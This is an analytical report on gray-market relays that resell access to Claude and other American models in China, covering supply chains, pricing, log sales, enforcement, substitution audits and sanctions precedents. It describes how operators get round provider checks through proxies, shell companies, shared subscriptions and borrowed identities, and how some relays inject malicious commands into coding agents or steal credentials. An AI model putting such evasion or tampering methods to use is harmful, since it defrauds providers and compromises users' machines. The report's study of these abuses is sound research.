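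An address that connects to an AI server need not belong to someone using a model, as Vectoral's later work shows. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the company put online in late October 2026, which appeared to offer free use of AI models. Over four weeks, 11,312 addresses sent them 426,832 requests. Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. About three quarters of the requests only asked which models were available, which version was running or whether the server worked. Counting requests instead of addresses would not have measured use much better, because a single client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times. The decoys were not relays, so the 6% does not carry over to Team Cymru's scan.

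Server counts are an even weaker measure of harm. One relay might help 500 people debug websites while another serves a single criminal or a distillation team, yet each counts as one server. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese laboratories used transfer stations for distillation, so some relays do serve distillation teams. Investigators can't identify those relays from a scan, because they need the content of the requests or records that connect accounts to people, and a scan doesn't provide either.

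### The limits of blocking by address

The scan is more useful for deciding what to do about relays. Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the affected AI providers, which could refuse connections from them. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. A provider that tried to cut off half of those relays by blocking whole hosting companies would have to block at least five, and probably many more. It would also cut off honest software firms that call the model from servers rented from the same companies.

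Blocking individual addresses would do less damage, but a relay can rent another server within minutes. A new address costs much less than a new account, so under the earlier replacement model, losing an address hardly affects a relay's profit.

Only 17 of the 304 relays, about 6%, sent traffic directly to Anthropic. Any others that supplied Claude must have reached it indirectly, so Anthropic would have seen a different address from the one in Team Cymru's list. Blocking the listed address would not affect those relays.

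Some relays probably hide behind residential proxies, which send traffic through the internet connections of ordinary homes. Seven of sub2api's 26 commercial sponsors sell such proxies. A request sent this way appears to come from a household in a permitted country, and blocking its address may also block the people who live there. In Krebs on Security (2025), Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient detects proxy networks, says that nearly all the lesser-known proxy services now resell each other's bandwidth. A relay that loses one supplier may therefore get the same household addresses from another. Brundage adds that some services try to confuse the systems that scan for them.

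A provider can still use a list of relay addresses to investigate accounts. If 40 apparently unrelated accounts have all connected from one listed server, they probably belong to the same pool, and Khilar's simulations suggest that identifying part of a group makes the rest much easier to find. The provider could ask those accounts for identification before banning any of them, which would protect an honest customer whose rented server once belonged to a relay. An operator can avoid the link by giving every account its own household address, but paying for the proxies makes each account more expensive to run.

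## What interviews and market investigations show

Server scans and payment ledgers reveal little about who buys relayed access or how sellers can offer it so cheaply, so reporters and researchers have asked people in the trade. Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the fullest description in a May 2026 study for ChinaTalk, based on public discussions, informal conversations and desk research. Several Chinese operators have also talked to journalists, mostly under false names. They know their own businesses but can only guess at the size of the market, and some have an interest in making their rivals look worse.

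### The supply chain

In Qian's account, a relay is in the middle of a supply chain whose members mostly don't deal with each other directly. The upstream suppliers include the account farms and phone-number platforms, as well as merchants who provide payment cards and engineers who study Anthropic's software to learn what its checks detect. The relay combines these supplies and replaces accounts as Anthropic bans them. The downstream buyers include users, as well as smaller resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao.

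Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so if a provider shuts down one relay, the account farms still have accounts to sell and customers still want Claude. Qian therefore expects a replacement within hours. This is plausible because opening a relay costs little. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) quotes an operator identified as Mo Li, who puts the cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700). Free software already handles the forwarding and billing.

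However, a chain like this is hard to replace if any one link is scarce. People willing to pass a face check in their own name are probably harder to find than phone numbers and email addresses, which are close to interchangeable. Qian doesn't say how many suppliers work at each stage, so it is unclear whether a few of them serve most relays. If they do, acting against those few would disrupt the market far more than closing relays one at a time.

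### Who the customers are

Qian criticises Anthropic and the White House for describing proxies as tools that a few Chinese laboratories designed for distillation. The customers Qian lists are mostly ordinary users: professors, students, hobbyists, independent developers and employees of technology companies. Some businesses also run internal work through a relay or build relayed access into their own products. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* also mentions startups, researchers and enthusiasts, many of whom think Claude is the best assistant available.

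Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who used relays before studying them, told 中国新闻周刊 that developers choose them for their low price and because one account gives convenient access to many models without the usual trouble over payment and location. A programmer in a supported country would also save money by using a relay, so opening Claude to China would remove only part of the demand.

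None of these accounts is based on a sample of customers, and even if nearly all customers are programmers, they may not produce most of the traffic. In a threat report of September 10, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, or about 1.6 million a day, according to *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a column for ZDNet Korea. If a busy programmer with a coding agent sends 200 requests a day (an illustrative figure), about 8,000 such programmers would produce the same traffic.

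### Why access sells for about a tenth of the official price

Qian gives the usual price as one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. The common description of "10% of the official price" is therefore slightly too low for the typical offer, although some sellers charge less. People in the trade give several explanations for the discount, some better supported than others.

| Explanation | How it lowers the price | State of the evidence |
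|---|---|---|
| Shared subscriptions | Many customers use up one flat monthly fee | Documented: an operator describes doing it, and common relay software is built for it |
| Promotional credit and discounts | The provider pays for part of the use | Several people in the trade describe it, without totals |
| Stolen cards and other fraud | Accounts cost the relay almost nothing | Participants and a lawyer describe it; its share is unknown |
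| Model substitution | The relay answers from a cheaper model | Documented by controlled tests |
| Inflated token counts | The customer pays for more tokens than the work needs | Asserted by participants; partly a side effect of switching accounts |
| Sale of users' logs | A data buyer covers some of the cost | Only asserted until September 2026, when Anthropic reported a case |

Shared subscriptions work because Anthropic charges heavy users of its flat monthly plans much less than it would charge for the same use through the API. Mo Li says his relay served up to several dozen people a day from one account. Suppose a relay pays $200 for a month of Claude Max, Anthropic's premium subscription, and charges 14 cents per dollar of use at official API prices. To recover the fee, it has to sell about $1,430 worth of use at those official prices. Whether it can do so depends on the plan's usage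 limits and on how long the account stays open.

Reselling promotional credit earns a relay little per account. Qian says that relays collect the $5 that Anthropic gives new API customers, which would sell for about 70 cents at the usual price. Mo Li says that some rivals sell free credit at as little as 3% of the official price, which would bring in 15 cents for the same $5. This is profitable only if a relay can create accounts in large numbers at almost no cost. A check that added even a dollar to the cost of each account would make this unprofitable, but it would hardly affect a relay that shares $200 subscriptions.

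As a rule of thumb, Mo Li says a relay whose costs are below a tenth of the official price is almost certainly using illicit supplies. He has an interest in drawing the line there, because it leaves out his own practice of sharing accounts, which he considers legal. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, names refund fraud as another illicit source. Qian also mentions accounts opened with stolen cards, but could not establish how much of the supply they provide.

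Customers can save less than a relay's low price per token suggests. When a coding agent resends a conversation, Anthropic charges less for the part its servers have recently processed. A relay that moves a customer between accounts loses this reduction, so the customer pays the relay's full rate for the same text at each step. Qian notes that outsiders can't easily tell this side effect from deliberate overcharging.

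### The market for logs

A relay can keep a copy of everything it forwards. A log from a coding session is good training material because it contains a real problem, Claude's attempts to solve it, and often a sign of which attempt worked. Developers told Qian that relays really made their money by selling logs. Qian called systematic sales unverified, but wrote elsewhere in the same article that users' data "demonstrably" reaches other buyers. Qian's evidence supports only the more cautious statement, because collections of Claude's answers circulate openly but nobody has shown where they came from.

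Better evidence appeared in the following months. On June 8, China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, warned in a public notice, *AI Transfer Stations*, that some relays lacked proper security and that data resale occurred "from time to time". According to 안, Anthropic said in its September report that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought relay users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor and used them for distillation.

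안 concludes that relays make up their losses on tokens by selling data. One purchase shows that there is a market for logs, but not that sales cover the typical discount, and nobody has published a price for logs. Model substitution also makes logs less valuable. A relay that secretly answers with a cheap Chinese model has no Claude answer to sell, and a data buyer may have as much trouble telling the difference as the customer does.

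A laboratory that runs its own relay wouldn't have this problem. In the same report, Anthropic said that MiniMax had operated a proxy service through a company that hid the connection. The service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. (안 discloses a business partnership with MiniMax in South Korea and no knowledge of how it trains its models.) If Anthropic is right, MiniMax could afford to lose money on every customer because it wanted the conversations. Such a relay also makes it harder to separate ordinary use from distillation, since a programmer who only wants help with a website may be producing training data for a laboratory.

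### People who lend their identities

Some suppliers meet stricter identity checks by finding real people to pass them. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people for this. Qian bases the claim on informal conversations and desk research, names no recruiter or recruit, and gives no numbers. The claim is plausible mainly because something similar happened with Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different person. Traders collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

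The recruits may suffer long after the account is gone, because a face, unlike a stolen card, can't be replaced. Whoever holds the images and documents can use them again to open bank accounts or apply for loans, and the lender or the police will then look for the person in the photograph. Qian presents these as possible consequences and describes no particular victims, but they are familiar from other kinds of identity fraud.

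Judging by the Worldcoin price, an identity check might add about $30 to the cost of an account. That would make a relay that depends on $5 free credits unprofitable, but it would add only 15% to the cost of a $200 subscription. Requiring identification may therefore push relays from free credits to paid subscriptions and increase demand for recruits. Limiting each person to one account exposes more people to harm, because relays then need more recruits. A recruiter can also sell the same person's identity to customers of several AI companies, because one company's limit does not apply at the others.

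### Resellers in Beijing

In October 2026, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported from an office building in Haidian, a Beijing district with many universities and technology companies. According to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other American models. The sellers rented offices alongside ordinary companies, which suggests they didn't expect to be raided soon.

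Other writers soon repeated the figure but left out that it came from a single occupant. 안 states it as fact, as do Dagher, Xiao and Feldman. The estimate for the whole country also changed. 안 gives The Information's range as thousands to tens of thousands of sellers, while IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relies on a Korean newspaper's summary, reports only "tens of thousands". Together, these articles provide only one occupant's count and one loose estimate. Team Cymru's server count does not show how many sellers there are, because one seller can run many servers.

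IANS reports that some sellers have adapted by creating shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud. Such a company has a real legal name, address and registration number, which Anthropic requires in its business check, and its registered owners need not be Chinese. Heavy traffic also looks less suspicious from a business than from a personal subscription. If the contract is with Amazon, Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice that the customer has no visible product or staff.

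### Access through overseas affiliates

Some large Chinese companies didn't need a relay. In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that Ant, the company behind Alipay, had given employees corporate Claude accounts. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which carries part of the story, says that staff reached these accounts through an internal network connected to Ant's Singapore entity. Five employees described a looser arrangement at ByteDance, which reimbursed personal subscriptions but did not provide the access itself. Other companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries with accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

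Anthropic's rules already covered all three arrangements, so the failures were in enforcement, each with a different cause. If Ant's Singapore entity held the accounts in its own name, Anthropic could have found the parent company with an ordinary ownership search. On Azure, Microsoft has the customer's details, so Anthropic needs Microsoft's cooperation. The ownership test applies only to companies, so when a ByteDance engineer uses a personal subscription, Anthropic has to work out that the engineer is in China.

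The Free Press Journal describes the practices as breaches of Anthropic's terms that break neither American nor Chinese law. It includes no reply from Ant or ByteDance. Anthropic replied that it prohibits access from China and any help in obtaining it, and that no other frontier company restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms incorporated outside China. It added that it works with partners to find and ban offending accounts. The reply did not explain how Ant's accounts got past the restrictions.

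Anthropic has been looking for signs of a user's location that an intermediary doesn't hide, such as the computer's time zone. Claude Code can detect these because it runs on the programmer's own machine. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that Alibaba banned its employees from using the program after reports of hidden code that could flag users who were in China or had links to Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar called the code an experiment, begun in March, to stop account abuse. Alibaba's ban helped Anthropic restrict access, but other customers may also object to a programming tool that secretly checks where they are. The method also works only on people who use Anthropic's own software.

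### Chinese enforcement against relays

Qian's study, published in May, described the Chinese government as not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models. The same month, a Shanghai relay operator known online as "Guapi" announced that his service was closing. 中国新闻周刊 reports that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. He was out on bail and expected a conviction. He had handed over his proceeds and could not refund his customers' balances. Another operator, quoted as Tang Ke, saw competitors shut down relays they had run for months.

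How many operators the police have pursued is unclear. TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦* (August 2026) describes ordinary operators queuing up to be arrested and deleting their social media accounts overnight. 中国新闻周刊 documents only Guapi's arrest. TMTPost dates that arrest to May, but if Guapi had spent 37 days in detention when he posted his announcement that month, police must have detained him by late April. His relay's monthly turnover had grown from 3,000 yuan to more than 50,000 in three months, so he was a fairly small operator.

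Shao, the criminal lawyer, says that getting around a foreign platform's technical checks may count as intrusion into a computer system under Chinese law. Shao estimates that a medium-sized operator with 10,000 users and a monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan could face three to seven years in prison. Arrest threatens the operator personally, whereas a provider's ban only removes one of the relay's accounts. Chinese police can also find the operator more easily than a provider can, because customers pay through WeChat and Alipay. But with thousands of sellers and only a few known arrests, each operator may still think the risk is small.

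The Ministry of State Security's June notice added to the pressure without banning relays. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry described a market with both legitimate and unreliable operators, and was worried about leaks and unauthorised transfers of data abroad. The full notice lists getting round foreign companies' access limits among the conveniences that relays offer. It also mentions a campaign by China's internet regulator against abuses of AI, but nothing in it suggests that Chinese officials want to enforce Anthropic's country list.

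Operators did change their plans. Tang Ke's supplier began to demand a licence for internet services, which requires a registered company with at least one million yuan in capital, and Tang Ke was preparing a more expensive service that would use only authorised models. Another operator, Su Ning, was moving into tools for making images and videos. However, the trade clearly survived. Team Cymru was still finding tens of thousands of relays in September, and the Haidian sellers were in business in October. The trade may have shrunk for a while, but nobody has comparable counts from before and after the arrest.

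A separate investigation began with Anthropic's September report, which accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending their customers' questions to Claude. Users of Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, thought that Kimi had answered. By 안's account, Moonshot passed on about 300,000 exchanges in ten days through 5,380 accounts in Singapore and Japan, an average of fewer than six a day per account. The questions were harder to detect than invented ones because they came from real people and varied naturally. Anthropic said that one user, apparently connected with the Chinese military, had asked Kimi to analyse footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and that Moonshot had forwarded the footage to Claude. In such a case, the end user reaches an American model without wanting to or knowing it.

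China's internet regulator questioned all seven companies that Anthropic had named, then narrowed its investigation to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator focused on data that may have reached Anthropic rather than on Alibaba's larger campaign. 안 attributes the choice to the direction the data moved: distillation brings American abilities into China, which officials had largely tolerated, but forwarding customers' questions also sends Chinese police and military data to the United States.

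## What tests of relayed models show

A relay's customer can pay for Claude and get a different model. To find out how often this happens, researchers have bought access from relays, put the same questions to the relay and to the official API, and compared the answers. They count results by endpoint, meaning one model as sold by one service, so a relay that sells eight models has eight endpoints.

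### An audit of three relays

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found relays by looking at other researchers' code. Of 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those sent requests to an unofficial address. The team searched GitHub for those addresses, found more code and more addresses, and eventually identified 17 relays used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four relays had closed by the time the paper was finished.

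The team audited three popular relays, which it calls A, E and H, between September and December 2025. It tested eight models on each, six from OpenAI and Google and two from DeepSeek. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, relay E was on average 2.64 points less accurate than the official services, and relay A was 9.81 points less. The worst result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, where the official model scored 83.82% and the three relays averaged about 37%.

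All three endpoints passed the study's identity test as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their results look like plain fraud. They also failed at nearly the same rate, each agreeing with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the questions. Three operators who had each picked a cheap substitute would be unlikely to match so closely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model but cut back the reasoning it does before answering. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4 scored around 80% on these questions in 2023 without such a reasoning stage. A cruder fault, such as a shared supplier cutting answers short, seems to fit better.

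### Recognising a model from its answers

Testers try to identify a model by its habits rather than by asking its name, because a relay can instruct it to give any name. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest method, which is to ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some options much more often than others, and these preferences vary between models.

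Suppose the official model, asked 1,000 times for a number from one to ten, picks seven 70% of the time. A relay using the same model should pick seven about 35 times in 50, and chance would rarely change that count by more than six or seven. If it picks seven only 20 times, it is probably using a different model or different settings. Miao and colleagues ask five such questions 50 times each and combine the results. Their method distinguished nearly all pairs among 16 models, and a test cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

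However, the test often can't distinguish a different model from the same model with different settings. When the team gave the real model an added instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of the tests. Larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, made GPT-6 Sol fail every time. Relays often add their own instructions, so a failed test shows that the service behaves differently but doesn't identify the cause.

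Zhang and colleagues used an older tool, LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into numbers and reports the closest match in a library of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the model being sold. Four of the 11 were DeepSeek models, which people in China can use anyway, and the other seven were American models.

| Relay | Model sold | Closest match | Maker of the match |
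|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | Zhipu |
| A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google |
| E | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | Zhipu |
| E | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google |
| H | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba |
| H | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | OpenAI |

In four of these seven cases the match is a larger or newer model from the same company, so the buyer still reached a restricted American model. The two GLM matches are probably wrong. On the mathematics test these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33%. A tool that reports the closest match will return one even when the real model isn't in its library. Among the 18 American endpoints, then, the only clear case of a buyer getting another company's model is GPT-4o mini on relay H, which also did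 badly at mathematics.

LLMmap's error rate is also in dispute. Zhang and colleagues got false alarms 3% of the time on endpoints they ran themselves. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that LLMmap misidentified 5 of 16 official models and raised 19 false alarms in 30 trials that varied the instructions and settings. At the rates in *KBF*, 24 honest endpoints would produce about 8 or 15 false alarms, so 11 would not be surprising. Fang and colleagues are promoting a rival method and had a reason to test LLMmap hard, but the error rate clearly depends a lot on the set-up.

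### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF, short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", is designed to cope with changed settings. It asks about moderately obscure facts that one model answers the same way every time and other models often answer differently. Easier questions, such as the boiling point of water, can't tell good models apart because they all answer correctly. If a fact is too obscure, a model's answer changes each time. A consistent mistake is as useful as a correct answer, because the test only checks whether the relay's answers match the official model's.

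The testers first have the official model generate facts with numerical answers, such as the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane (126°C). They ask each question again under different settings, keep those with steady answers, and usually drop those that a cheap model answers the same way. They then repeat the remaining questions to measure how often the official model's answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was 4.3% on 681 questions. Because that measurement could be low by chance, the method assumes a rate near the top of the plausible range, about 6.4% for Opus. A relay fails if its answers differ from the official model's more often than chance would explain at that rate, which for Opus means on roughly 8% of the questions.

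In controlled tests, KBF caught all 155 substitutions that might save a seller money or trouble. It raised no false alarms on 16 official models, or on 28 more question sets that the team prepared later. With only 44 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The questions can also go out of date. After six months, one of 11 official models, GLM-5, no longer matched its own earlier answers, perhaps because its provider had changed it.

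Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were Claude models. On one platform, Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from the official version's on 47.9% of questions. Changed instructions had caused far smaller differences in most of the controlled tests. GPT-5.4 passed on all six platforms. Across the full survey of eleven platforms, the team flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, including 10 of the 21 that sold Claude.

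A relay may also substitute only some of the time. Let *d* be the relay's disagreement rate, *s* the official model's disagreement with itself, and *f* the rate if a substitute answered everything. The substituted share is then roughly

(*d* − *s*) / (*f* − *s*)

Another platform's Opus disagreed on 19.7% of questions. If *f* is 50% (an illustrative value), that platform substituted another model on about a third of requests, and the rest still reached Claude.

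### Prices, hidden instructions and repeat tests

The newest test, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared the accuracy of 20 relays selling current models, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, with that of the official services. It flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices and two of the ten that did not. With so few relays, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern on seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, where the cheaper version failed on five and the more expensive one failed on one. Zhang and colleagues, however, found no link between price and lost accuracy. Cheap relays are probably less likely to match the official service, but a high price does not guarantee that a relay will.

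When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 relay-model pairs had gained or lost a flag. One relay that had passed earlier now sometimes returned the answer that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes returned the correct answer, perhaps because it was sending part of its traffic to an older model. Some of the other changes were small enough to be noise.

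Some flagged relays may be delivering the real model with extra instructions. The official API counted 36 input tokens for one short question, while three relays reported more than 4,400. One relay selling Claude typically added about 59,500 tokens, apparently because it wrapped each request in a coding tool's instructions. This would be consistent with a relay that shares coding subscriptions, though a relay can also invent the count. Extra instructions can greatly affect accuracy. In a pilot, Opus's correct answers rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the team removed an instruction about refusing.

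The same test can miss real substitution. In a simulation where a quarter of requests for Astra went to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, it detected the substitution only 4% of the time. The sample also leaves out much of the Chinese market, because Wu and colleagues tested from the United States and chose services that had English websites and took cards or PayPal.

Buyers can lose quality even when the model is genuine. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which work like aggregators. In 25-turn conversations, they told the model a preference early on, changed it midway and asked about it at the end. Some services lost track of the preference, which can happen when a gateway drops the start of a conversation to save tokens. The team also found undisclosed model substitution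 and charges that did not match published prices.

### Relays that tamper and steal

A relay can also alter a genuine answer. This is most dangerous with coding agents, because the answer may contain a command that the customer's computer runs. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid relays from Taobao and other online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay on an isolated machine and planted bait, including keys to an Amazon cloud account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

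One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen relays led to someone using the Amazon keys, and one led to the theft of the wallet's contents. These were worth less than $50, according to Crosley (2026) in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. All the thefts involved free relays. But the sample included only 28 paid relays, so up to a tenth of all paid relays could be stealing keys even though the tests found none.

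Short tests miss some attacks. One relay attacked only after the first 50 requests, and another only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses, perhaps partly because they sent standalone requests and ran none of the returned commands.

A request may also pass through several relays, and customers usually choose only the first, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 coding sessions, which exposed 99 credentials, and in 401 of them the agent was running commands without approval. When relays are chained like this, even one willing to help a provider identify an end user may know only which relay sent it the request.

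Liu and colleagues tested three defences that customers can use themselves:

- Blocking commands that download or install anything from outside an approved list stopped every basic attack in a simulation, at the cost of blocking 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the rule got round it every time.
- Screening for unusual commands caught 89% of plain attacks and about half of the disguised ones.
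- A log of all traffic prevents nothing but shows afterwards what a relay could have seen.

None of these proves that an answer is what the model wrote. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their answers cryptographically, so that the customer's software can detect any change. A signature would not protect secrets in the request, which the relay reads before the provider does. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026) argues that workable defences have to suit the incentives of users, relays and providers. Providers have mixed incentives to sign answers, because a signature that names the model would also let a customer in Shenzhen confirm that an unauthorised relay sells real Claude.

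### How much access leaks, and to whom

A programmer in China who pays for Claude but gets Qwen has not got past Anthropic's restriction. Counts of servers, customers or sales include such cases, so they overstate how much access gets past it. Anthropic's own totals avoid this error because they cover only exchanges with Claude.

The size of the overstatement is unknown because nobody has weighted the test results by traffic, but it is probably smaller than the headline failure rates suggest. About half of the Claude endpoints in the KBF survey passed, as did every GPT-5.4 endpoint, and some that failed probably sent part of their traffic to Claude. Substitution probably reduces casual use more than distillation, because a laboratory that wants Claude's answers for training can test its relays and drop the bad ones, while a student may never notice. A KBF test costs at most 67 cents for the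 models Fang and colleagues priced, plus some official access for comparison.

Better testing could even increase leakage. Zhang and colleagues note that websites now test relays for buyers and some services display "model verification passed" badges. If buyers can rely on these checks, relays that deliver the real model will win customers from those that don't.

When a relay sends a dangerous request to another company's model, the original provider's classifiers can't block it, and the other model's safeguards may be stronger or weaker. Zhang and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the relays. Under another, GPT-5 mini's scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through relay A. A lower score doesn't necessarily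 mean better safeguards, because the first attack scrambles the text and a model that can't unscramble it also gives a harmless answer. Some relays refuse too much. In the repeat test by Wu and colleagues, one relay's Claude refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. Researchers who study a model's safety through a relay may therefore publish results that don't apply to the official model.

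Buyers have their own reasons to avoid relays, including the risk of stolen keys, altered code and inflated bills. These risks should matter most to companies, which have valuable code and can often afford an alternative. They will deter fewer individuals, who have less to steal and usually can't tell a bad relay from a good one.

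## Enforcement cases against firms that sold through resellers

The risks to buyers won't close the relay market, so enforcing access restrictions depends largely on what the law can require of sellers. No AI provider is known to have paid a penalty because a reseller gave a barred user access to its model. But US authorities have penalised software companies, an electronics wholesaler and a bank in similar positions. The published decisions describe what each seller knew and what it could have found out.

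### SAP's partners and the downloads from Iran

SAP, a German maker of business software, reached Iranian customers mainly through its sales partners. According to OFAC (2021), partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold licences and maintenance to companies outside Iran, which supplied users in Iran. SAP called these companies "pass-through entities". The users downloaded the software from servers in the United States, so US sanctions applied even though SAP is German.

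SAP could have matched most downloads to a country by checking the network address each file was sent to. Internal audits in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 found that it was not doing so. The executive board learned of the problem in 2010, but SAP introduced the check only in 2015, although its American delivery contractor had been able to do it for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products* reports more than 20,000 releases of software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran between 2010 and 2017. The vast majority went to 14 companies that SAP's partners knew were Iranian fronts.

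SAP could have noticed other warnings without any technology. Some partners advertised their Iranian business on their websites. From 2011 to 2016, whistleblowers reported sales to front companies, and SAP eventually confirmed their reports. Some managers already knew about the sales, and SAP staff once travelled to Iran to win business.

SAP's cloud sales resemble model access more closely, because the customer uses a program that runs on the seller's computers. SAP's American subsidiaries sold subscriptions to customers outside Iran, who gave access to about 2,360 users inside Iran. SAP had started buying these cloud businesses in 2011. Its own reviews found that they generally lacked proper sanctions controls, and some had none, but SAP let them keep operating separately. A small compliance team in the United States was supposed to coordinate their controls, but it didn't have enough staff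 or authority.

SAP reported itself and paid a little over $8.4 million. It gave up $5.14 million of gains to the Justice Department and paid $3.29 million to the Commerce Department, which also required three audits over three years, according to BIS's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021). OFAC settled for $2.13 million but treated the other payments as covering it. SAP also dropped the partners that sold to Iranian companies, had an outside auditor review partners' proposed sales, and dismissed five employees.

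SAP spent more than $27 million on the new controls, over three times what it paid the government. Even so, a company that waited to be caught would be taking a risk, because OFAC could have sought up to $56 million from SAP, and the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute largely because SAP had come forward.

### Microsoft's resellers in Russia

Microsoft's resellers often knew more about its customers than it did. The company's Russian subsidiary found customers and negotiated bulk deals with them (OFAC, 2023). A reseller then agreed the final price, signed the contract and collected the money. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year. Between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft supplied about $12.1 million of software and services to sanctioned companies and places. Most of the 1,339 apparent violations involved blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea.

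Microsoft's involvement continued after each sale, because customers activated and managed the software through its servers. OFAC counted this as providing services to barred parties. The agency advised companies that sell through resellers to know enough about end users with whom they may have a continuing relationship. An AI provider serves the end user with every request, so it could hardly argue that its responsibility ended when it signed up the reseller.

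In some sales programmes, resellers gave Microsoft incomplete or inaccurate information about the final customers, and Microsoft did not get it elsewhere. Even when Microsoft had the information, it often failed to recognise blocked customers. Its screening did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers stored in its different databases. The screening also missed unlisted companies owned by blocked persons, and blocked names written in Cyrillic or Chinese, although many customers used those scripts. Some Russian employees deliberately evaded the screening. After it rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a blocked Russian oil and gas company, they placed the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym.

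Microsoft found the problem in a review it had started itself, and reported it. The combined penalty, given in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Microsoft to Pay Over $3.3M in Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023), was about 27% of the value of the sales. Microsoft closed the accounts, disabled the licence keys and reduced its number of Russian resellers. It also began to screen customers continuously instead of only at each transaction. Disabling a key worked because each key belonged to one customer. If a provider disables a relay's credential, it cuts off everyone who uses that relay, and the barred customer can return through another.

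OFAC raised SAP's standard penalty by 62%, from $1.32 million to $2.13 million, and halved Microsoft's, from $5.96 million to $2.98 million, although Microsoft had sold over three times as much to barred users. OFAC doesn't say how much each factor counted, but SAP's executives had ignored repeated audits, while OFAC found no evidence that Microsoft's American managers knew about the sales. A seller that looks for violations and reports them can therefore expect better treatment than one that ignores its own auditors.

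### Selling to a distributor: the Epsilon case

SAP and Microsoft settled, so no judge tested OFAC's reasoning. Epsilon Electronics, a California wholesaler of car audio equipment, challenged its fine in court. It had sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai, and OFAC fined it $4,073,000 in 2014 because the goods were meant for Iran. In *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. TREA, et al* (Griffith and Silberman, 2017), the appeals court in Washington issued two opinions, which differed on whether most of OFAC's findings could stand.

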